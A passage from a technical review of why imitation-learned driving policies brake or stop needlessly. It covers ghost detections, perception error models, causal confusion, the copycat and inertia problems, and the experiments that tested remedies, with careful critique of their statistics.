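When the plain policy's input showed ghosts as certain detections, the car drove 24% slower on average. Its jerk also rose by 18%. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as jolting. With the same kind of ghosts in its input, the Soft BEV policy drove as fast and as smoothly as the plain policy did without ghosts.

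A simpler remedy is thresholding, which discards low-confidence detections before they reach the policy. Bühler and colleagues tried a three-sigma cut-off, which relies on knowing how the scores are distributed, and it brought the plain policy back to 4.0 metres per second. When they shifted the average scores by up to 0.2 in either direction, so that the cut-off no longer fitted, the speed was 3.9. They conclude that naive thresholding is not enough, but by their own figures it recovers 70% to 80% of the lost speed without retraining.

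It is also unclear how much of the remaining advantage comes from the grid. The Soft BEV policy received scores and had met ghosts in training, while the plain policy had done neither. Bühler and colleagues didn't include a policy trained on ghosts without scores, which would have separated the two effects. Some indirect evidence suggests that exposure to errors isn't enough by itself. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan driving benchmark, tested an imitation planner in closed loop. The planner scored 0.67 out of 1 with accurate object boxes and 0.64 with random errors in the boxes' position and size. A version trained on the erroneous boxes did worse in both tests, at 0.60 and 0.59. Those errors included no ghosts, so the comparison is loose.

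Bühler and colleagues excluded speeds below 1 metre per second from the average so that waits at traffic lights would not distort it. This also excludes any time the car spends stopped for a false detection. The average therefore probably understates how much time the plain policy lost, and it would not show whether the Soft BEV policy also stopped for false detections.

### Two collisions against none

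The plain policy slowed for false detections but had no collisions, while the Soft BEV policy had collisions in 5% of its runs. One would expect this if a policy that ignores faint detections occasionally ignores a real object.

The numbers are too small to confirm this, though. Bühler and colleagues don't give the number of runs, but the success rates in their other tests are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 runs per configuration. If so, 5% is two collisions. If the two policies were equally safe, the Soft BEV policy would have both collisions about one time in four. Zero collisions in 40 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 7%. Bühler and colleagues also say the collision figures have low statistical significance.

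The table as a whole contains a slightly stronger hint. The four configurations that discard or discount faint detections each have a collision rate of 5%, and the other two have no collisions. Each configuration had 40 runs, so the totals are 8 collisions in 160 runs and 0 in 80. If the runs were independent, a split like this would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The runs aren't independent, though, because every configuration drives the same fixed routes and one awkward junction could cause a crash in each. A few hundred varied runs per configuration would be enough to tell a true collision rate of 5% from one of 1%.

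Bühler and colleagues also varied how often ghosts appeared. The Soft BEV policy completed 97.5% of its runs with a ghost probability of 5%, 92.5% with 10% and 95% with 50%. With 5% and various shifts in the scores, it completed 90% to 92.5%. If each setting had 40 runs, these results range from 36 to 39 successes, with no trend. They suggest that a tenfold increase in ghosts does not drastically lower the success rate. But crashes and stuck cars both count as failures, so the success rate doesn't show whether the policy erred towards caution or risk.

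### A LiDAR detector and a shorter view

In a more realistic test, the team replaced the artificial scores with the output of PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They trained it on 100,000 simulated LiDAR sweeps. The plain policy used only detections with a score above 0.5, and the Soft BEV policy used all of them. With a 32-beam LiDAR, the plain policy collided in 10% of runs and the Soft BEV policy in 5%. With a 64-beam LiDAR, both collided in 5%.

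The difference with 32 beams would be four collisions against two, which is weak evidence that Soft BEV is safer than a cut-off. The test does show that the policy still works with a detector whose score distribution was not in its training data. Bühler and colleagues reported only collisions for this test. Speeds would have been more relevant to needless braking, because they would have shown whether the policy also avoids slowing for the false detections that a working detector produces.

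They also tested how far the policy needs to see. The policy still completed 97.5% of its runs when it received only objects within 18 metres. With a radius of 12 metres the rate fell to 57.5%, and with a half-circle of 6 metres it fell to zero.

A range of 18 metres is enough because the car travels at 4.2 metres per second, or about 15 km/h, and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops it in under 2 metres. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the same braking takes 90 metres. A motorway policy therefore needs detections of objects much further away, where detectors are less accurate. The 32-beam detector's average precision, a summary of precision and recall scored out of 100, was 95.8 for cars within 25 metres and 74.5 for cars within 50 metres. For pedestrians, it fell from 61.8 to 29.0. The Soft BEV results therefore provide little evidence about phantom braking on motorways.

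### Ghosts that persist with high confidence

Bühler and colleagues used artificial ghosts that were brief and usually had low scores, which made them comparatively easy to ignore. They did not test a ghost that stays in place with a high score.

Such ghosts are a realistic concern because radar waves and laser pulses can bounce off a surface and make an object appear in the wrong place. In the experiments of *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024), ghosts accounted for 40% to 60% of false detections. These detections had passed a confidence cut-off chosen to balance precision and recall. For LiDAR, *Ghost-FWL* (2026) examined reflections from glass, which can make a person appear behind a glass wall. With baseline processing, a detector classified 67.9% of the ghost reflections as pedestrians. Filtering ghost points out of the LiDAR data before detection reduced this to 1.34%. Where such a filter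 is available, the policy does not have to distinguish the ghosts it removes from real objects.

An experiment with simulated robot arms suggests that a policy may have more trouble discounting persistent errors than brief ones. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained policies on human demonstrations after adding random errors to the recorded position of the object to be picked up. The policies learned to give the position reading only a partial weight of

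$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the added errors and $V$ is the variance that remains when the policy estimates the object's position from the arm's own state. The arm's state is a useful clue because human demonstrators steer towards the object. In one task the weight was 0.25, so an error in the reading had only a quarter of its full effect on the next action.

Much of that protection disappeared when the policies controlled the arm. A constant error in the reading draws the arm towards the wrong place, and the arm's position then seems to confirm the wrong reading. In all 15 policies that passed Malili's preset checks, the arm followed a constant error more closely than $\alpha$ implies, and in 8 of them it followed the error fully.

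Something similar could happen in a car. The expert slows for real objects and not for ghosts, so in the training data a low speed is a clue that the object ahead is real. The Soft BEV policy receives the car's speed as an input, so if a persistent ghost made the car slow down a little, the lower speed could make the ghost resemble a real object and cause more braking. This is a conjecture, and the robot policies faced a misplaced object, not a nonexistent one. Tests with ghosts that vanish after two or three frames would not reveal the problem.

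The Soft BEV study also does not show how well the method works with human demonstrations, which include hesitation and reactions to things the sensors missed. Hanselmann and colleagues did use human driving, and the errors of actual detectors.

### Modelling a real detector's errors

A perception error model takes the true positions of the objects in a scene and generates what a given detector might report. It lets engineers test a planner against many possible errors without simulating the sensors.

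Some earlier models could generate ghosts, but Hanselmann and colleagues point out that these gave only one output for each scene. Others could produce many different errors for the same scene but left out ghosts. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) used a small network that predicts whether the detector finds each real object and how far off its reported position is, so it can hide or move a real car but can't add a ghost. They first adjusted their driving system until 100 random samples of such errors in each scenario caused no collisions, then searched for errors that did.

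Hanselmann and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, built a model that imitates a detector's errors. They used nuScenes, a set of 1,000 real traffic recordings, each 20 seconds long, with the true objects annotated twice a second. They trained a detector on one part of the recordings and ran it on another to collect its errors. They then trained a transformer network to reproduce the detector's output from the true objects and a map.

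For each object, hidden variables determine the error, and different values give different plausible sets of detections for the same scene. The model uses another 128 slots, which correspond to no real object, to generate false detections. These include duplicates of a real car at the wrong depth, which are typical of camera-based detectors. Removing the slots made the model less realistic, widening the gap between its precision and that of the detector DETR3D from 0.038 to 0.051 on Hanselmann and colleagues' measure.

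Hanselmann and colleagues modelled three camera-based detectors separately, because each makes its own kinds of errors. The errors also depend on the car. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a published detector to a car with a different set of five cameras. Its mean average precision for vehicles was only 0.041 out of 1, even with the correct calibration. Corrections that left the detector's weights unchanged raised it to 0.420. A policy that has learned to discount one detector's false detections may therefore need retraining, or at least new tests, when the detector or the cameras change.

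### Searching for errors that cause a crash

Hanselmann and colleagues tested a planner that receives the detected objects, a map, the car's speed and a route command, and outputs a path for the next three seconds. They trained a separate version on each detector's output to copy human drivers. Each version's training inputs therefore included its detector's false positives, unlike those of Bühler and colleagues' plain policy.

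For each scene, the search begins with the most likely errors. It then changes the hidden variables in small steps, each in the direction that brings the planned path closer to another road user. Each variable must stay within one, two or three standard deviations of its mean, so the errors remain plausible. The search succeeds if the planned path hits something within 100 steps, and it gets up to five attempts per scene.

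| Detector | Actual detections | Most likely modelled errors | Search within 1 s.d. | Within 2 s.d. | Within 3 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

With BEVFormer, the widest search raised the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision from 3.36% to 6.20%, an increase of 85%. The increase was 65% with DETR3D and 75% with StreamPETR. For DETR3D, Hanselmann and colleagues checked the errors behind these failures and found them no larger than the detector's real errors on the same recordings. Errors of ordinary size can therefore cause a failure if they occur in an unlucky combination.

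The 6.20% is the share of scenes in which a deliberate search found a dangerous set of errors or the planner failed anyway. It is not a forecast of how often the planner would crash, and the table does not show how often such errors would occur by chance. Hanselmann and colleagues also did not report a collision rate with perfect detections, so it is unclear how much, if any, of the initial 3% or so is due to perception.

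The collision rates don't separate false detections from the other errors the search can introduce, such as hiding a real car, moving it, or changing its reported heading or speed. The effect on the planner still resembles phantom braking. The errors mostly changed the car's speed along its path rather than its steering, and the failures included sudden braking as well as sudden acceleration in stationary traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner is biased towards driving straight ahead, which is common in driving data.

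The test is open-loop, so it may overstate some failures. A real driver behind might have avoided some of the collisions, and the planner never gets to replace a bad plan when the next detections arrive. The search also misses some failures because it counts only collisions, not needless stops on an empty road. EMPERROR is good evidence that imitation planners are sensitive to realistic perception errors, but it doesn't measure how often they brake for objects that aren't there.

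### Later planners that use uncertainty

Later work has not shown that any planner handles false detections better than Soft BEV. Most of it concerns other kinds of uncertainty, and the tests differ too much to compare scores. *UAP-BEV* (2023), for example, reports better driving in CARLA than earlier methods that ignore noise in the overhead view, but this noise includes more than false detections.

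*UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty in the map that a car builds as it drives. Its network estimates how uncertain each point on a road edge is, and the planner rejects paths that come too close to uncertain edges. Adding this to VAD, an existing end-to-end planner, reduced the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.17% and the rate of conflicts with the edge of the drivable area from 1.39% to 0.80% in an open-loop test on nuScenes.

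The overhead map in *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in form to Soft BEV. It gives every point a probability of being drivable. The planner scores each candidate path by its least safe point, and uncertainty pulls that point's score towards a neutral 0.5. On difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other traffic does not react, adding the map raised the overall score from 59.70 to 66.55 and adding its uncertainty raised it to 69.19, so most of the improvement came from the map.

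SUPER-AD also uses uncertainty, but it steers away from uncertain areas, whereas Soft BEV lets a policy drive through a faint object. Ryu and colleagues added a lane-keeping term to the training partly because the planner tended to leave its lane to avoid uncertain areas. If such an area is actually clear, leaving the lane is a false positive response. A planner that takes uncertainty into account can therefore swerve more often than one that ignores it.

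Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, studied excessive caution more directly. Their planner is an optimisation program that keeps the car out of a zone around each road user's predicted position, and the zone grows with the uncertainty of the prediction. They compared two learned predictors in closed loop on nuPlan. One of them, HAICU, can use the detector's uncertainty about what kind of object it has found. With an eight-second horizon, the planner scored 0.79 using HAICU and 0.55 using the other predictor. nuPlan doesn't include uncertainty about object type, so HAICU could not have used it in these tests. Shah and colleagues attribute the higher score to better-calibrated predictions.

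They also scaled HAICU's uncertainty up and down. Dividing the variances by four raised the car's progress along its route from 0.60 to 0.70 of the expert's, but cut the average time to collision from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. The margins of error overlap, so the results only suggest that overstated uncertainty makes a car needlessly hesitant and that correcting it reduces the safety margin somewhat.

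Other planners check whether the uncertainty matters for the next decision. The planner in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates several plausible versions of the scene and compares the resulting plans. If an object's identity or position would change the plan enough, the car queries a larger vision-language model in the cloud. In CARLA, this halved the number of unnecessary queries, compared with querying at fixed intervals, and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%. The planner is again an optimisation program, not a cloned policy.

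*Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2020) proposes a planner that can delay deciding whether a doubtful object is real. It prepares one plan that ignores the object and another that treats it as real. Both plans share the same first stretch, which the planner chooses by weighting the two plans' costs according to the probability that the object exists. While the object is still far enough away, a low-probability detection causes only a slight slowing. Taş and Stiller note that a phantom's low probability often drops to zero within half a second, in which case the car carries on.

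They reported no experiments, but the design includes a safeguard that Soft BEV lacks. The car may follow the shared stretch only if it would still have room afterwards to stop before reaching the object. This condition applies no matter how improbable the object is, so a ghost that does not disappear will still stop the car.

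## Experiments on misleading cues when perception is correct

A policy can brake, stop or swerve needlessly even when every object in its input is real and in the right place. This happens when the policy learns in training to rely on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, and the cue then appears on the road when the action isn't needed. This error is called causal confusion, and a better detector does not fix it because the objects were already detected correctly.

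### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn from the same recordings of a person driving. One network's input shows the road and the dashboard, and the other's is the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so the light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver brakes, and the rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings almost perfectly. The network with the masked image can't use that rule and has to learn to brake in response to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian. Both networks reach a low training error, but only the network with the masked image drives well.

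In this scenario, the bad policy fails to brake for a pedestrian because the brake light is off. Because any braking turns the brake light on, the same rule could also prolong a needless stop, much as in Spencer and colleagues' yellow-light example.

De Haan and colleagues represent the problem as a causal graph. The state at time $t$ consists of factors $X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t$, such as a pedestrian's position or whether the brake light is on. Some of these factors have an arrow to the expert's action $A^t$. The previous state and action, together called $Z^t$, have arrows to all the factors. The brake light has no arrow to the action, but it still predicts the action, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. This correlation holds in every recording of the expert, including those the developers set aside for validation. It fails when the policy drives, because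 the policy's own actions now switch the light on and off, and this covariate shift is how causal confusion leads to errors.

An intervention would expose the light. If someone switched it on and off by hand while the expert drove, the expert's braking would not change. The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is built on this idea. They train one network to act as a separate policy for every possible set of causes. A string $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones marks which factors the policy may use, and training minimises

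$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\, G]),\, A\big)\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the factors by the string, so that a zero blanks a factor out. The network $f_\phi$ also receives $G$ itself, and training draws a new $G$ at random each time. Afterwards, setting $G$ gives the policy that ignores the light, or the policy that ignores the pedestrian, without any retraining.

With 30 factors there are over a billion strings, far too many to try, so the method chooses among them by scoring each factor. It picks a string, lets that policy act for one episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear regression of reward on the factors used. It then picks strings with promising factors more often. If episodes earn more reward when the light is blanked out, the light's score falls and the final policy ignores it. In another version, an expert labels the situations where the candidate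 policies disagree most, and the scores depend on agreement with the expert.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input, which in the games meant showing it as a small number on the screen. In Pong, adding the number lowered the error on held-out recordings but also lowered the score in play. With their remedy, the policies for the two control tasks learned to ignore the previous action and recovered most of the lost reward after tens of episodes. In two of the games, the policy matched the score of a policy that never saw the number, and in the third its score improved. DAgger needed hundreds of expert labels to do as well on one control task and tens of thousands on the other. In the Atari games, however, expert labels did not help, and only trial episodes worked.

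Nobody has shown that this method works for driving, and de Haan and colleagues describe their tests as simpler synthetic settings. The method needs input that is already separated into factors. When they mixed the three inputs of one control task by a fixed rotation, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A camera image mixes factors in the same way, and the network that separates them may do so badly. Choosing a policy by trial also means letting bad policies drive, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

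### More history, worse driving

For evidence from driving, de Haan and colleagues used an experiment that Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) had run for a different purpose in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. That experiment trained a policy on 2.5 million frames to imitate the navigation program of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policy received a camera image and an overhead map of nearby cars and pedestrians, and chose one of nine actions, such as "left, slow" or "straight, stop". In one version, the map also showed the car's own past positions.

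| Measure | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Adding past positions made the policy better at predicting the expert's actions but much worse at driving. The values in the first row are average negative log-probabilities, not perplexities, since a perplexity cannot be below 1. If the logarithms are natural, the policy with history typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 43%, compared with 37% for the policy without it. An engineer choosing between them on recorded data would therefore have picked the policy with history, which covers about half the distance of the other.

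Wang and colleagues ran ten drives at each of eight locations, and the results varied a great deal from drive to drive. But when they drew the overhead map with north at the top instead of the direction of travel, history again improved the prediction and the distance again fell, from 235.85 to 96.70.

The experiment is weaker evidence about needless stopping in particular. The game's own driver took over when the car got stuck or had not moved for 30 seconds, so an intervention can follow either a crash or a false positive response. Wang and colleagues don't separate the two for this comparison. Collisions also nearly doubled, so the policy with history was not simply too cautious.

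### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues counted the stops in their NoCrash benchmark, where a policy drives 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The training data come from one simulated town, and the hardest tests use another town in unfamiliar weather. They attribute a failure to the inertia problem if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit.

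Even a single stop strongly favours this fault. If a car waits 20 seconds at a red light and the recording has ten frames a second, "stay still" is right in 200 frames and the driver pulls away in one. A policy that has learned "if the speed is zero, stay at zero" is wrong in only one of those 201 frames. When that policy drives, any stop can become permanent, including one it made for no reason.

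Codevilla and colleagues found that this failure became more common with more training data. In the empty town with new streets and new weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving ran out of time in 4% of drives and succeeded in 90.67%. With 100 hours, it ran out of time in 42% and succeeded in 55.33%. These cars were not waiting for others, since the town had no other traffic. In regular traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28%.

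They attribute this to how little variety the extra 90 hours added. All the recordings came from a town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the larger set contained many more standing cars but hardly any new reasons to stand or go. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding 90 varied hours. The effect was also uneven. In the new town with familiar weather, timeouts in empty streets fell from 12.67% to 7.67% with the larger set, while in the training town they hardly changed.

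Longer training also made the policy, which often stood still for no reason, more likely to run red lights in the new town and weather. The share of traffic lights it crossed on red there rose from 64% to 78% with more data, whereas in the empty training town it fell from 47% to 27%.

To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues added a speed-prediction branch, which estimates the car's current speed from the same image features that the network uses to choose the controls. To estimate speed from a single picture, the network has to use cues such as free space ahead, bends and traffic lights, which are also good reasons to drive fast or slowly. The policy then depends less on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, the branch raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. These gains could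 come from fewer needless stops, fewer crashes or both, and Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that never restarted.

### Two policies from the same data

Chance in training can also determine whether a policy stops too often. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks with the same design and the same 10 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They tested both in dense traffic in the new town and weather. One had learned a poor braking policy and often ran into the back of other cars. The other crashed less and completed more routes, but ran out of time more often because it tended to stop even when there was no danger.

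The training loss gives little reason to prefer one of these policies. It measures the distance from the expert's action, so it is the same whether a policy brakes too much or too little by a given amount. Codevilla and colleagues estimated that success rates in dense traffic varied by as much as 42% across twelve training runs. Starting from weights trained on ordinary photographs reduced the variation from 23% to 4% in the empty town, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic.

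This makes it harder to compare remedies. If a new method halves the number of needless stops in one trained network, the random seed may be responsible rather than the method. A developer would also benefit from training several networks and looking at stops and crashes separately before choosing one.

### Reacting to a construction site in another lane

The policies in the previous experiments used camera images, so they may have failed to see something. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) removes that doubt by giving its policy the road layout along with a list of the true objects in the CARLA simulator and their exact positions, sizes, headings and speeds. The policy imitates PDM-Lite, a hand-written program that can solve all the scenarios in CARLA's current test suite. It drives well by the usual measures, with a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short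 CARLA routes.

Gerstenecker and colleagues changed one thing in a scene's object list, ran the policy on the altered list and looked at the path it planned. Moving a construction site in an object list only requires changing a few coordinates, whereas moving one in a camera image would require editing the picture convincingly. Everything else in the list stays the same, so a change in the plan must come from the edit.

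The original scene had a construction site in the car's own lane, and the policy correctly planned a path around it. The researchers then moved the site to the opposite lane. The policy still planned to swerve, as though the site were in its own lane. It did the same when they put the site beside the road on the right. Both responses are false positives, even though the policy was given the exact position of every object.

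When they instead left the site in the lane but removed the traffic cones behind the warning sign, the policy planned to drive straight into the sign. It had evidently learned to use cones as the cue to go around, without learning to check whether anything blocked its path. It didn't need to check during training, because construction sites were the only source of static objects in its input and the standard CARLA scenario always puts these sites in the way.

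### Braking before anything has happened

In another CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car, which has to brake. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their policy slows down before the parked car has moved.

This follows from the policy's training target. For each moment in the recording, the policy learns to predict the expert's path over the next two seconds. If a parked car pulls out one second from now, that path already includes the braking, while the object list still shows a row of stationary cars. The training example therefore pairs "parked cars" with "slow down", even though the expert did not foresee the car pulling out. CARLA uses a distinctive arrangement of parked cars for this scenario, so the policy can recognise it in advance. Gerstenecker and colleagues write that the policy picks up spurious cues or "even hallucinates the reason for braking",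 and that this can cause random braking.

The early braking looks like foresight in this scenario because the parked car always pulls out. On a street where parked cars mostly stay parked, the same reaction would be a false positive.

It can also lead to a crash. CARLA times the parked car's move by the speed of the approaching car, so braking early delays the move. The policy's car then gets closer to the still-parked car than the expert ever did. When the researchers placed the policy's car less than 6 metres from the parked car, the policy stopped slowing down and planned to drive at 36 km/h into the path of the parked car, which was about to pull out.

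As a precaution against needless stops of the kind seen in NoCrash, Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's own speed out of the input. The policy had done worse with it in early tests, which they attribute to causal confusion. But without it, the policy seems to use the speed limit as a substitute. When they raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the policy planned to stop closer to the pedestrian, as if the car were going faster and needed longer to stop.

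They also removed pedestrians who stand still from the object list. The simulator makes a pedestrian walk only once the car is close enough, so a car that stopped too early to let the pedestrian cross could otherwise wait forever. This fix is sensible in CARLA, but a real car could not ignore everyone who is standing still.

These edited scenes show what the policy reacts to, but Gerstenecker and colleagues present just a few of each kind and do not report how often the policy swerves or stops needlessly on ordinary routes.

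### Why copying the last action pays

In NoCrash, the policy that stays stopped repeats its last action. The same can happen with steering, or with braking while the car is moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) called this the "copycat problem". A policy that receives several camera frames can infer from them what the car was just doing, even if it doesn't receive its past actions directly.

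Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, derive a simple condition for when this occurs. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the share of "changepoints", frames in which the expert's action differs from what one would predict from earlier actions. A policy that only extrapolates from past actions is wrong in just those frames, so if each mistake counts as 1, its training error is $\epsilon_{CP}$. Let $\theta^{R*}$ be the parameters that would drive best. Training prefers the copying policy if

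$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}$$

that is, if the best driver's error on the recordings exceeds the share of changepoints. In the example of the red light, copying costs one mistake in 201 frames. A policy that watches the light and misreads it in two frames costs two, so training favours the policy that never sets off again. Wen and colleagues note that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some other set of parameters might beat both.

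The remedy is to give changepoints more weight when training the driving policy. A small network first learns to predict the expert's action from past actions alone. Where it predicts wrongly, something on the road must have made the expert change what they were doing, so those frames are treated as changepoints. If the frame in which the light turns green counts five times, a policy that copies the previous action has a loss of 5, while one that watches the light still has a loss of 2.

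Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, changed the network instead. One part receives the last several frames and learns to predict only the change in the expert's action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. The previous action is of little use for predicting this change, so the features this part learns contain less information about that action. A second part chooses the action from those features and the current frame. During training, the second part's errors do not feed back into the first, which would otherwise learn to pass on the previous action. When the errors did feed back, the number of successful drives fell from 52 to 45.

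The table gives successful drives out of 100 in NoCrash's dense traffic. The policies in the last two columns did not receive the car's speed and had to work it out from the frames.

| Policy | Wen and colleagues, with speed | Wen and colleagues, no speed | Chuang and colleagues, no speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Several frames | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Several frames, past ones dropped at random | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
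| Several frames, adversarial training | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Several frames, DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |
| Several frames, extra weight on changepoints | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Several frames, predicting the change | – | – | 52.0 |

When the policies received the speed as an input, the extra weight only brought the multi-frame policy back to the level of the single-frame policy, removing the harm done by history without making history useful. Wen and colleagues suggest that speed is the main thing a single image lacks in these recordings, where traffic is mostly light. When they withheld the speed, the single-frame policy nearly always failed, and the extra weight gave a real gain.

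The adversarial method in the table, from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trains the policy's internal features so that a second network can't recover the previous action from them. It did well on tasks with a few numerical inputs, but the paper reports no significant improvement with images. Randomly dropping past frames, a method from the ChauffeurNet driving policy, made almost no difference here.

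In Wen and colleagues' test, DAgger did worse than one might expect with 120,000 expert labels. It drove faster than their policy (18.5 against 14.9 km/h) but had more collisions (60 against 43), so needless stopping does not explain all of its remaining problems.

Giving changepoints extra weight could cause false positives. If a human driver once braked for no visible reason, the small network would fail to predict it, and the frame would get extra weight. Wen and colleagues mention that noisy actions could produce bad policies in this way, although this didn't happen in their experiments, where the expert was a program and had no lapses of attention. They also found that with too much weight, the policy sometimes failed even to stay in its lane.

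### Counting the stops themselves

Success rates don't measure how much of an improvement comes from fewer needless stops. Chuang and colleagues tested this more directly. They took moments from recorded drives in which the car was moving and the policy rightly chose to keep going, then replaced the past frames with copies of the current one so that the car seemed to have been standing still. The road ahead looked the same, so a policy that reacts to the road should still drive on.

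The ordinary multi-frame policy switched to stopping in 40.88% of these cases. Extra weight on changepoints reduced this to 22.96%, and predicting the change in action reduced it to 16.18%. This is the clearest measurement of the copying fault, which both remedies reduced but did not remove. These percentages don't measure how often the policy would stop needlessly on the road, because a moving car never produces six identical frames. But a car that has just stopped does produce them, and the policy's tendency to remain stopped would matter in that situation.

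Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, reported both kinds of failure. Their system compresses an overhead view into 128 factors, and a statistical test keeps those whose past values help predict the car's speed. Only two pass, both related to the car in front. A small network sets the speed from these two factors, while an existing imitation planner chooses the path. The researchers counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car barely moved for at least 15 seconds before the time limit.

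| Policy | Stayed stopped, training town | Hit a car, training town | Stayed stopped, new town | Hit a car, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| Existing planner alone | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Planner with two selected factors | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| Planner with all 128 factors | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| Planner with poorly separated factors | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |

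The constant-speed car never gets stuck but hits another car in 71% of its drives, so a low rate of getting stuck doesn't by itself show that a policy drives well. The version with poorly separated factors rarely hits anything because it hardly moves. Samsami and colleagues' system gets stuck less often and has fewer collisions than the existing planner, which is better evidence of improvement than a fall in only one of those rates.

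Whether selecting causes explains the gain is less clear. The version that used all 128 factors got stuck slightly less often than the one that used two. It hit more cars, but with 100 drives per town, the differences of 4 and 7 percentage points could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in needless stopping seems to come from the separate speed network and the well-separated factors. Selecting two factors helped more when the researchers adapted the system to a third town with only 100 examples. Errors there fell from 38% to 29%, but the car still got stuck in 20% of drives.

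More recent remedies have not yet shown a comparable reduction in needless stops. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes causal confusion to noise in the expert's paths that nothing in the scene explains, and uses perception to supervise the planner. It reports a 48.64% success rate on Bench2Drive, where Gerstenecker and colleagues list four other sensor-based policies at 50% to 69%. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of the demonstrator's gaze to encourage the network to attend to the same places. Its driving tests cover the ten Bench2Drive tasks that seemed most prone to causal confusion, so they don't measure how much it would help in ordinary driving.

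### What carries over from the simulator to human driving

Some of these failures are largely due to CARLA. On real streets, no unique arrangement of parked cars always precedes a car pulling out, and construction sites are not always in the driver's own lane. PDM-Lite takes nearly the same path around an obstacle every time. The program that Codevilla and colleagues trained their policy to imitate kept to 35 km/h on straight roads, slowed for pedestrians by a fixed formula and never overtook. Such regular behaviour makes shortcuts unusually reliable in training. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that some of their findings may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to their expert, and recommend more varied obstacles, timings and demonstrations.

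The tendency to copy past actions should depend much less on the simulator. Human drivers also wait at red lights for hundreds of frames and hold the pedals steady for long stretches, so changepoints are rare in their recordings too. Wen and colleagues trace reports that history harms cloned policies back to 2006, before CARLA existed.

The reversal that Wang and colleagues found with a programmed expert also appears in planners trained on recordings of human drivers. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared planners on nuPlan, whose recordings come from real roads. Planners that received the car's past motion matched the recorded driving better than planners that received only its current state, but did significantly worse when they controlled the simulated car. Planners also learned shortcuts from the current speed and acceleration, and randomly hiding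 some of these values during training improved closed-loop driving.

*CarPlanner* (2025) likewise found that randomly masking past positions and current speed improved an imitation planner's closed-loop scores. The same masking made a planner trained by reinforcement learning worse, because it interfered with estimating how good each action was. Developers who move from cloning to reinforcement learning therefore can't assume that methods that helped with cloning will still help.

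Hawke and colleagues report a solution to causal confusion that let them give their policy motion information for both steering and speed. Across all their tests, their learned policies drove 35 kilometres on public roads. That distance is enough to show that such a policy can drive in a city, but far too short to measure how often it stops needlessly.

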